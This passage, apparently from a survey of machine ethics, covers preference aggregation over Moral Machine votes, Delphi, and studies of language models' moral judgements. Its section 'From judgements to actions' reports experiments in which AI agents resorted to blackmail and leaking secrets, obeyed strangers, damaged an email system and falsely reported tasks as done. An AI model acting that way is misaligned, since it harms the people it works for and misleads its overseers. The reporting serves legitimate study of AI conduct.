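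In an invented example, two voters choose between options described by two features, the number of lives saved and whether the car breaks the law. Option (1, 0) saves one life legally, and option (2, 1) saves two lives illegally.

| | Weight on lives saved | Weight on law broken | Utility of (1, 0) | Utility of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Second voter | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
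| Average | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first voter would choose the illegal option with probability Φ(0.5), about 69%, and the second would choose the legal one with probability Φ(1.3), about 90%. The averaged model ranks the legal option higher, by 0.6 to 0.2, so the car obeys the law and one more person dies than under the illegal option.

If a third voter has the same weights as the first, two of the three usually prefer the illegal option, but the legal one still wins, by 0.73 to 0.63, because the second voter's margin is so large. It isn't obvious that a large margin should have this much influence. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so it can only represent a very consistent voter by giving that person large weights. Somebody who always spares the passengers, whether from deep conviction or to finish the survey quickly, will therefore pull the average further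 than somebody who wavers.

### Why the voting rule hardly matters

Voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Plurality counts how many voters rank an option first. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats head to head. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice between such rules makes almost no difference in their system.

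Their proof uses a relation they call *swap-dominance*. The averaged model is noisy, so it gives each possible ranking of the options a probability, which they treat as the share of voters who hold that ranking. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* swapped. With a third option *c*, for example, the order *a*, *c*, *b* must be at least as common as *b*, *c*, *a*.

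In this model, an option with higher average utility always swap-dominates one with lower average utility. The top option must therefore win, or at least tie, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. All three rules above meet these conditions, so the car can skip the election, compute one score per option and choose the highest. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) tried other definitions of dominance, including one based on majority preference, and found the same winner. It also said that nobody should be able to gain by lying about their preferences or by voting several times, which is hard to prevent on a public website.

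The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. Voting rules diverge when voters disagree, but the third step has already replaced a million different voters with one noisy average voter, so the rules agree. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might represent the population better, but note that their theory of aggregation would not cover it.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, a model that averaged the individual voters' models chose the same winner as a Borda count over those models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The two methods disagree when a minority's preference is much stronger than the majority's. If two voters prefer one option by 1 and a third prefers the other by 3, the averaged model picks the third voter's option and the Borda count picks the one the first two prefer.

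These percentages measure how well the average represents the individual models, not how well those models represent people. Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't test the latter on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would collectively choose in a new dilemma. Instead, they simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the fitted models led to the right collective choice only 74.6% of the time, rising to 88.2% with 100 answers. Moral Machine voters gave about 14 answers each for 23 features, so many of the individual models must be poor. Richard Kim and others later improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each voter's model is also based on everyone else's answers.

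### When context changes the weights

Suppose the road is empty at night and the second voter minds breaking the law much less, with a weight of −0.5 instead of −1.5. The average becomes (0.6, −0.5), and the illegal option wins 0.7 to 0.6. A system fitted to answers that didn't include the time of day would still choose the legal option.

Adding "night" to the list of features would not fix this. It is night whichever option the car takes, so the feature cancels out when the program subtracts *y* from *x*, and its weight has no effect. The designer would need a separate weight for breaking the law at night. Some later preference models let one feature alter the effect of another, but someone still has to include the right feature, much as a programmer has to write a logic engine's exceptions in advance.

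The people an aggregator learns from may also be hurried or bored when they answer, and the fitting procedure cannot separate the effects of this irrelevant context from their values.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting for relevant context when a decision is made. They aggregate moral theories instead of individual voters. Each theory assigns every action a score and has a *credence*, a weight representing the share of people who support it, with all credences adding up to 1. The usual method multiplies each theory's score by its credence, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

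One example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. One room holds insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts. Another holds an unconscious patient who will die unless the robot comes. FROBO can fight the fire in only one room. A utilitarian calculation favours saving the insulin, but it depends on a forecast about the blockade that a small robot with little time could easily get wrong. FROBO can follow the rule "fight fires where someone is in immediate danger" without predicting how long the blockade will last.

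Szabo and Modgil therefore let the credence in a theory differ from action to action. They start with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the rule-based theory. For the left room, they multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 because the forecast is unreliable, which reduces it to 0.06. They then rescale the two credences to add up to 1, which gives 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule-based theory. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 because the prediction that the patient will live is reliable under both theories.

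In a second version of the example, the robot has even less computing power. The two theories are act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of every act, and two-level utilitarianism, which requires following rules where they exist and calculating where they don't. The left room scores higher under both theories.

| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
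|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

For the left room, both theories depend on the same unreliable calculation, so they lose credence in the same proportion and their relative credences don't change. For the right room, the two-level theory has a rule about saving lives and keeps its full credence, while act utilitarianism still depends on a calculation and loses most of its credence. The right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2, although neither theory favours it. With the original credences, it would have lost by 1.2 to 2.2.

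This result violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation can arise for a class of aggregation methods, including the usual weighted total. They don't consider it a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. At Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. Similarly, the left room's total puts more weight on a theory that gives low scores, and the right room's on one that gives high scores.

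The comparison seems to count against them, because the pooled figure was the misleading one at Berkeley, and its equivalent here is the robot's decision. The reversal also depends on where the zero falls on a theory's scale. If 3 is subtracted from both of the two-level theory's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory still scores the left room higher by the same amount, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. With fixed credences, such a shift would lower both totals equally and could never change the order. Giving less weight to an unreliable calculation is reasonable, but multiplying credences action by action allows an arbitrary choice of scale to determine the robot's decision.

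Another of Szabo and Modgil's examples applies directly to the Moral Machine. Suppose people judge that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall and kill its passenger to spare three pedestrians. In the real tunnel, the car could also scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that once this option exists, sacrificing the passenger may be admirable but is no longer required. The voting system cannot represent this change, because an option's score depends only on its own features. As a result, removing losing options never changes the system's winner under the Borda count or Copeland's rule, a consistency that Noothigattu and colleagues consider a virtue.

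### Whether people give the same answer twice

All of this assumes that people's preferences are steady enough to measure in one sitting. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis included 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second, leaving out those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

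When nearly everyone agreed about the right patient, people almost never changed their minds. On the three controversial questions in the second study, they departed from their own usual answer about 12% to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 participants gave the same answers throughout. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (on one question, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. They wavered most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Those close cases are also the most useful to a modeller for working out where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

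Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time on average, only about six points more than models of two different people (73.4%). Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to 60 answers, since models of simulated participants who followed a fixed rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

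A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same in 404 people who completed three to five sessions in which eight features described each patient. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The study split participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady the models fitted to each session were. Individually fitted models made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people in the less steady half on both measures than for the 147 in the steadier half on both. For the less steady group, errors also tended to increase with time since fitting. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no fixed model can match a person who answers the same question both ways.

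Some of the change seemed systematic. Over the sessions, the steadier participants relied more and more on the feature they already considered most important. They may have been working out what they really thought, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make the earlier answers better evidence. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so an aggregator that uses only choices has no basis for selecting which answers to learn from. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which puts such dilemmas to language models, also describes hesitation as pervasive in the human studies.

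### Whether the models capture how people decide

Even a perfectly consistent person may not decide by adding up weighted features. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation and had each talk through three choices between patients.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some participants, for instance, gave a patient with two children no more priority than a patient with one, because they cared only whether the patient had any dependents. A linear model can't represent this, because it gives every additional child the same weight. Other participants cared about dependents only if the children or the patient were young, so the weight they gave one feature depended on the value of another. Several ignored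 small differences, or went down a list of priorities and stopped at the first one that separated the patients.

Four participants changed their opinion during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours were irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". When the interviewers described five decision strategies, many participants said that assigning weights to features came closest to what they did, but they could rank the features only roughly and couldn't give numbers.

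Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their interview participants may have relied on factors they never mentioned. Twenty people are also too few to show how common each strategy is. But a linear model will misdescribe anyone who uses a threshold, no matter how common thresholds are.

How much this matters depends on the aim. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that first transforms each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then compares the patients. It predicted 90% of choices in each of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies. Plain logistic regression, a close relative of the model in the voting system, predicted 90% and 89%, so the more faithful model was barely more accurate on real people's choices.

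For simulated decision-makers whose rules Cousins and colleagues had written, the new model was 89% accurate and logistic regression 85%. The linear model was known not to match the decision process but still got most answers right, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a model describes how people judge. The linear model is usually good enough if the aim is only to predict choices. It is less suitable for understanding moral cognition, or for an adviser whose users expect it to weigh things as they do; one person interviewed about kidneys complained that AI systems "don't think like me".

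### Whether an aggregator infers anything

Fitting weights to choices is statistical inference, because the program estimates a voter's unseen weights from the voter's answers. The result is a fact about the voter rather than a moral conclusion, and the program would run the same way on non-moral choices, such as those between sofas.

Applying the weights looks more like symbolic inference, because the features and the instruction to pick the highest score are both explicit. Someone can set the weight on breaking the law to zero and work out that option (2, 1) will now beat option (1, 0), much as they can delete a rule from a logic engine. But a rule such as "a competent patient's refusal is binding" is a claim that a person can accept or dispute, while the weight of −1.0 is an average of the two voters' weights, −0.5 and −1.5, and isn't the weight that either of them holds.

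For the same reason, the system isn't a reason-generating procedure. It can show that breaking the law lowered an option's score by 1.0 and that two lives raised it by 1.2, but not why the law should matter that much. The only further explanation available is that people chose that way, because the data doesn't include their reasons.

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, describe a logical alternative. Suppose one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person would rather do the reverse. These statements contradict each other, but a weaker one may be compatible with both: saving the one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without the dogs. George and Ozaki's method derives such statements, each of which must follow from someone's stated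 preferences and contradict no single statement by anyone else. There may be no middle ground, or more than one, whereas averaging always produces a number. That matters for a car without brakes, which needs an answer, but a hospital committee might learn more from statements its members can all accept.

The objection that machine morality reduces moral judgement to inference over symbols applies only loosely to preference aggregators. But like logic engines, they work from a prepared description. If something influences people in a real situation but is missing from the list of features, it can affect the output only by accident.

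### The case for voting without a theory

Defenders of aggregation can accept most of this, because they don't claim to have modelled moral thought. Ethicists have argued about the right principles for centuries, and carmakers and hospitals can't wait for them to agree. People who disagree about what is right may still agree on a fair way to decide, as citizens do when they accept the result of an election they lost. On this view, the decision gets its authority from the procedure, even though the averaged weights express nobody's principles.

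Noothigattu and colleagues add that principles can be included later. If a society agrees on a rule, engineers can apply it first and use the vote for cases the rule doesn't settle. They also expect much of the noise in individual answers to cancel out, and they cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and others that the aggregate may be morally better than any single person because individual mistakes cancel out too. This is a fair reply to the finding that people waver, provided that they waver in different directions, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most people share. If tiredness pushes most participants towards their single favourite feature, adding more participants will make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

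The choice of features is harder to defend on procedural grounds. Moral Machine voters could express a preference between men and women, or between doctors and executives, because the site's designers had included sex and profession as features. Voters could say that a car should ignore these features only by answering as though they hadn't noticed them. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the features are contentious and that they leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. A vote can't settle which features belong in the model if voters see only dilemmas built from those features. Boerstler and colleagues also point out that averaging can let majority preferences outweigh minority views.

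It also matters who votes. The Moral Machine began as research into how people judge, and its voters were whoever visited the site. Several members of the same team helped build a version for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The procedural argument is much stronger for these voters than for a website's visitors, because they knew the problem and had to live with the results.

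## How language models are trained or prompted to judge

*LLM moral modelling* means training or prompting a large language model to produce or predict moral judgements. The three main approaches are to train a model on human verdicts, to put the question to a general-purpose model, and to have a model extract the morally relevant features and pass them to a separate formula. A logic engine or a preference aggregator uses only the features its designers chose in advance, but a language model can work from a written description, so details such as a patient's grief or an empty road can affect the verdict if they are mentioned. Some of these models can now act as well as judge, which raises the question of whether good judgements lead to good conduct.

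### Training on human verdicts

Delphi is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but it is still the clearest example of the first route because its builders released the model, the data and a detailed account of its failures. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements on many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did this at scale.

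Their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgements on everyday situations. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Another 144,000 come from short narratives, 28,000 from a collection of potentially offensive social media posts and 21,000 from ETHICS. ETHICS, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tests whether models can predict verdicts under justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The Norm Bank uses only the benchmark's short common-sense scenarios, which have clear answers.

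A program rewrote each record as a query with an answer. From the rule about feelings, it made one statement for Delphi to accept and a reversed one ("it is rude to protect the feelings of others") for Delphi to reject. It turned other records into descriptions of an action, sometimes with a setting or a motive, and paired each with a label (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". The builders then trained a language model with 11 billion weights on these pairs. The model's earlier training had covered common-sense questions, which matters because judging whether it is wrong to ask a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does.

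Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, write the usual objective for such training as

minimise −Σ log p(*j* | *s*)

Here *s* is a described situation, *j* is the judgement an annotator gave, and the sum runs over all the pairs. A pair adds about 0.1 to the total if the model gives the annotator's answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training lowers the total, so it raises the probability of whatever the annotators wrote. Talat and colleagues point out that, at best, the model's answers will match the results of a poll of the same population taken when the judgements were collected.

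No step in this procedure involves explaining why an act is wrong. Delphi outputs a verdict of a few words, so it barely generates reasons, and the objection that machine morality trains the giving of reasons doesn't apply to it. The objection still applies in one respect, because Delphi learned from verdicts that people gave on sentences about situations they weren't in.

On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched the annotators' 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data. A model can't learn much about morality from so few examples, so a good part of the gap probably reflects the Norm Bank's own conventions, such as which acts it treats as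 matters of personal choice. The automatic scoring also counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer, which makes the task easier.

Delphi's verdicts changed with context when the description included it. It judged that killing a bear is "wrong", that killing a bear to save a child is "okay", and that killing a bear to please a child is "wrong". In 259 situations that the builders wrote with extra details of this kind, every shift in Delphi's verdict went in the same direction as people's, and 74.5% also matched in size. Including such details in the training data improved accuracy. Training on a mix of plain actions ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") led to 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set seven times as large that contained only plain actions.

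### The dispute over snippets and averages

Talat and colleagues object that Delphi treats snippets such as "stealing money if you are bored" as stand-ins for situations. This example leaves out who steals, from whom and how much, and they argue that it may be impossible to specify in advance which missing details would matter. They also dispute that all the data concern morality. Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice, and the right answer to "should I do my homework?" depends on whether the question is about desires, goals or rules.

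Jiang and colleagues defend the wide range of judgements by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That defence applies to talking loudly in a library, but hardly to a soy allergy, which is neither a moral nor a conventional matter. Their 259 situations partly address the problem of context. Delphi can use a relevant detail once a writer has supplied it, but someone still has to know which details to supply.

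The central objection to Delphi is that it turns description into prescription. Jiang and colleagues present it as a model of what certain Americans judge, yet its output is "it's wrong" rather than "most of our annotators would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues argue that giving a moral verdict is normative whatever its source. A survey can record that people disagree, but a single verdict has to favour one view, and Delphi's usually favours the average. Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the guesses could centre on a true weight and their average came very close. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and a model trained on European opinion could inherit that prejudice without making it right.

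In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues state that Delphi's outputs are predictions of judgements, not endorsements, that its annotators were mainly educated, white Americans, and that it isn't ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions. But they also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences while another model wrote stories. That use treats its verdicts as a guide, so these caveats are a complete answer to criticism only when Delphi is used to predict judgements.

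Their test for bias also holds a descriptive model to a normative standard. They gave Delphi 8,094 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right, and counted every disagreement as a fault. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with about 6% of those about social class, such as statements about poor or homeless people. A descriptive model fails when it departs from its annotators, but this test penalises departures from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That standard is sensible, but by using it they concede much of what Talat and colleagues argued.

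Jiang and colleagues accept the need for such a standard. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should correct common opinion as well as be corrected by it, and Jiang and colleagues tried two corrections in that spirit. First, they took queries that the public had typed into a demonstration version, had annotators correct the wrong answers, and trained the model on the results. Its disagreement with the human rights statements fell to 0.7%.

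The second correction joins Delphi to something like a logic engine. A program splits a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part, adds verdicts from ten rules such as "do not kill", and marks the verdicts that clash. A solver then identifies those that fit worst with the rest and chooses a final verdict. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged trick queries (the builders give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as a hard example) and lowered it by 2% on the Norm Bank. It also lets users trace a verdict to its sources.

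Neither correction deals with accountability. Anyone can ask a crowdworker to defend a verdict, but Delphi's verdicts recombine many workers' answers, and nobody is accountable for them. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that work like seat belts, which protect people without understanding ethics. They would leave moral decisions to humans, with machines at most assisting. The pill dispenser that won't release a second dose within four hours is one such safety measure. Jiang and colleagues argue that supervision and regulation are incomplete safeguards, given the speed, scale and complexity of modern AI systems. They also point out that millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions. General chat models will give a verdict to anyone who asks, which makes it hard to keep moral decisions away from machines.

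### Asking a general model

The second route is to prompt a chat model, which requires no special training set of moral judgments. A researcher types in a dilemma and the model returns a choice, with reasons if the prompt asks for them. The model has already been trained in two stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, and developers then use examples and ratings to train it to follow instructions and give answers they approve of. Both stages include plenty of moral material, but neither is designed to predict the moral judgments of a particular group.

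*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured how closely language models' choices in Moral Machine-style dilemmas follow people's, and whether larger models follow them more closely. The study covered 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion weights, counting different versions and reasoning modes of a model separately. Each configuration judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas.

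For each of nine factors, such as age, species or crossing legally, Takemoto computed how much changing that factor alters the probability that the model spares a group. If a model spares young groups 50 percentage points more often than otherwise similar old ones, its score for age is 0.5. The nine scores form a vector, and *D* is the straight-line distance between the model's vector and the one for the site's human visitors, so it doesn't depend on right answers to individual dilemmas. With only two factors, a model at (0.8, 0.6) and humans at (0.5, 0.2) would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart.

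Distance fell as size, *S*, increased, according to the relation

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to people, because 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79. Halving the distance takes a model roughly 1,000 times larger, which is most of the size range that Takemoto covered. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50), and models of similar size still differed a good deal, especially the small ones. Takemoto calls the relation a scaling law, but a plain logarithmic curve fitted almost as well (R² = 0.47), so the data give little reason to prefer a power law.

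Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also brought models' judgments closer to people's. Takemoto's fitted coefficients imply that it shortens the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion weights and by about 9% for one with 100 billion, and that the effect disappears somewhere above 500 billion. Release date made no difference after allowing for size and reasoning, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear.

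The law describes agreement with an average on one kind of dilemma. A model could give age the same weight that people give it on average and still disagree with most individuals. A shorter distance also doesn't mean a better judgement. If visitors to the site favoured people of high status, a model that ignored status would count as further from human judgement. Takemoto concedes that nobody has established how much a shorter distance matters in practice, and that the study can't isolate the effect of size because larger models also tend to have bigger computing budgets and better training. The study relies on published estimates for models whose developers keep their size secret. Van Duijn and colleagues add that the models' preferences in Takemoto's earlier work were exaggerated, in that they were close to all-or-nothing while people's were graded.

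This result gives critics of reason-giving some support. Large models came close to people's average choices with little or no help from extended reasoning, as one would expect if such choices depend mostly on patterns that nobody has to spell out. Reasoning helped where those patterns were weaker. But the result covers only choices about written scenarios, and the critics' main claim is about conduct.

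### Extracting features for a separate formula

In the third route, the language model reads the situation and fills in numbers, and a formula turns them into a predicted judgement. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, tried this with GPT-4 on MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short stories in which somebody may have a good reason to break a rule. The stories involve jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property, or breaking a rule that researchers made up, which bans cannonballing into a pool beside a tent where children are making art. Many people judged each story, and the system has to predict how many of them accepted the act.

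In one story, a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to break all the windows in his neighbour's house without the neighbour's permission. GPT-4 estimates what it would cost to undo the damage. A formula from earlier psychological work then gives the probability that a person finds the act acceptable:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × damage)))

The parameter β is the number of dollars offered per dollar of damage at which opinion is evenly split, and γ sets how sharply opinion changes around that point. Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.005 (both values are invented). If the windows cost $400 to replace, the inner bracket is 1,000 − 800 = 200 and *p* is about 0.73. If they cost $600, the bracket is −200 and *p* drops to about 0.27.

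Kwon and colleagues compared three versions. In the first, GPT-4 also proposes which features matter, such as whether someone is threatening Hank's son, and a regression fitted to people's judgements weights them. In the second, the features come from psychologists' models, and a regression again weights them. The third also uses the psychologists' models to combine the features, except for the swimming pool, which had no such model. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, and mean error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who accept the act. "Guided reasoning" means the model worked through steps from theories of moral reasoning before it answered. InstructGPT predates GPT-4.

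| Method | F1 | Accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT alone | 53.9 | 64.4% | 0.38 |
| InstructGPT, guided reasoning | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4, guided reasoning | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4's features, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' features, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Psychologists' features and models | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 |
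| The same, with people estimating the features | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 |

Kwon and colleagues report a gain of almost 20 points in F1 over the previous best method, InstructGPT with guided reasoning. Nearly all of that gain comes from switching to GPT-4, which scored 83.2 on its own and had slightly higher accuracy than all three hybrids. The main improvement is in the mean error, which fell from 0.29 to about 0.10. The hybrids predicted both which side was larger and how divided people were. They had an advantage in predicting the division because their regressions learned from people's judgements in the same studies, while GPT-4 alone did not.

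The rows on guided reasoning are evidence about whether reasons are worth having. Guided reasoning improved the older model, which Van Duijn and colleagues take as a sign that borrowing the structure of human reasoning brings models closer to people. But the same technique cut GPT-4's F1 by 16 points. Following theorists' steps made a capable model worse at predicting ordinary judgement, which supports the critics, at least where the aim is descriptive.

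In Kwon and colleagues' second experiment, though, explicit structure worked better. Its stories describe a lake where people could switch to a powerful new fishing hook. One person using the hook does little harm, but if everyone who wanted to use it did, the fish might die out. A formula based on Kant's question of what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same compares how well off people would be if nobody switched with how well off they would be if everyone interested did. GPT-4 alone got half the cases right, with a mean error of 0.44. When it only supplied estimates for the formula, the system got every case right, with a mean error of 0.13.

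The error fell further, to 0.06, when the formula used people's own estimates. GPT-4 had worked out the consequences for the lake exactly as the experimenters had, whereas people's estimates began to drop before the number of fishers reached the point of collapse. In the stories about Hank, people often overestimated the cost of repairs and GPT-4 did not. Because GPT-4 judged the facts more accurately than people did, its estimates were worse at predicting their conclusions. The formula representing moral reasoning worked well, but the model didn't capture how people perceive a situation before they start to weigh anything. The objection to symbolic inference is that it has much the same gap.

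### From judgements to actions

All three routes produce judgements, but a model that works as an agent, with access to email or files, also acts, and its judgements can be a poor guide to its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Aengus Lynch and others, who gave models from several developers control of email in an invented company. They then created conflicts with the models' goals, for instance by having the company change direction. In some cases, models from every developer resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to competitors, although they had scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement.

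Van Duijn and colleagues also describe a live trial by Natalie Shapira and others. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had lasting memories, email and the ability to run commands on a file system. Some requests were harmless and others were meant to cause trouble. Agents complied with strangers who had no authority over them and gave away confidential information. One attempt to delete a secret damaged the email system without deleting the secret. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

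Both experiments support the critics of reason-giving. In the invented company, the models misbehaved only once they had autonomy and conflicting goals. Models that had judged well on paper then acted badly, like the nurse at the end of her double shift. A developer who rewarded only good verdicts and good reasons could miss this problem.

But neither experiment compared ways of training, so they can't show that reasons are the wrong thing to train. A fair test would train one model on verdicts with their reasons, another on the same verdicts alone and a third on examples of good conduct, then put all three under the same pressure. Some of the failures may also have little to do with moral principles. Shapira and others found that their agents misrepresented whom they served, what other people knew and what their own actions had achieved. An agent that wrongly believes it has deleted a secret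 needs a better grasp of the facts, whatever its principles.

Jiang and colleagues came a little closer to training on principles when they gave Delphi 100 further examples for each part of ETHICS, including the parts on utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Delphi's accuracy was between 2.5% and 100.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of the two models it was built on. Training on everyday verdicts had therefore made it easier to learn the verdicts of particular theories. But Delphi was still trained on verdicts that fit a theory, without the arguments for them, and the test measured only further verdicts.

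Verdicts can still affect what another system does. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in a text-based game. In Jiang and colleagues' own test, a story-writing program consulted Delphi's verdicts before settling on a sentence. Human raters found the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% more caring, fair and loyal than those from the strongest alternatives, and the writing was no worse.

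An engineer can build a machine that checks its own judgement before it acts, whereas nobody can ensure that a tired nurse does so before she holds out the cup. A model of judgement could therefore be a useful part of such a machine even if the critics are right that judgement only weakly influences human conduct. But the model would have to judge real situations correctly, where the relevant facts are not all put into words as they are in a story or a text game.

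## How language models' judgements respond to context, and whether their reasons explain them

When a language model justifies a verdict, the text often looks like symbolic inference because it states principles, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. The computation that produces the text looks quite different, so whether language models treat morality as symbolic inference is a separate question for the text and for the computation.

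### What a model computes and what it writes

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model produces text. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or single character) in its vocabulary, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training objective doesn't require the model to weigh the values at stake, and nobody can delete a single rule from its learned weights the way they could from a logic engine.

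Researchers can find and change some morally significant representations inside a model, but they have to run the model to learn which verdicts change. Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Karami and others, who distinguished these kinds by applying a simple linear formula to a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer found an activation pattern linked to how strongly a model responds to context, and could strengthen or weaken the response by adjusting that pattern.

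A language model's computation isn't symbolic inference by the definition used for logic engines, but the text it writes might be. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so only reasons written before a verdict can influence it. If a model wrote down a rule and some facts and then followed them, it would be doing symbolic inference in its text, regardless of the underlying arithmetic. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites the worry that such text merely reproduces the style of reasoning. Experiments can test whether it does, and whether verdicts respond to relevant context and ignore irrelevant context.

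Although the experiments are recent, by December 2026 newer generations had replaced every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model they tested, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Context that ought to matter

Sauter and Schirmer started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good cause, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly ("terrified screams"), and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. Twenty-two models answered every version 60 times, with different question forms and both orders of the options.

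In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The variations pushed nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed rules strictly in the original dilemmas moved about as far as the others. Sauter and Schirmer switched off extended reasoning for the main test, and switching it on made very little difference.

They call all three kinds of context morally relevant because each is known to shift human judgement, which is a descriptive standard. Many people would say family ties create real duties, but the screams add no new fact, since the hostages are presumably terrified in either version. If a judge ought to reach the same verdict however vivid the description, some of this sensitivity to context is a fault.

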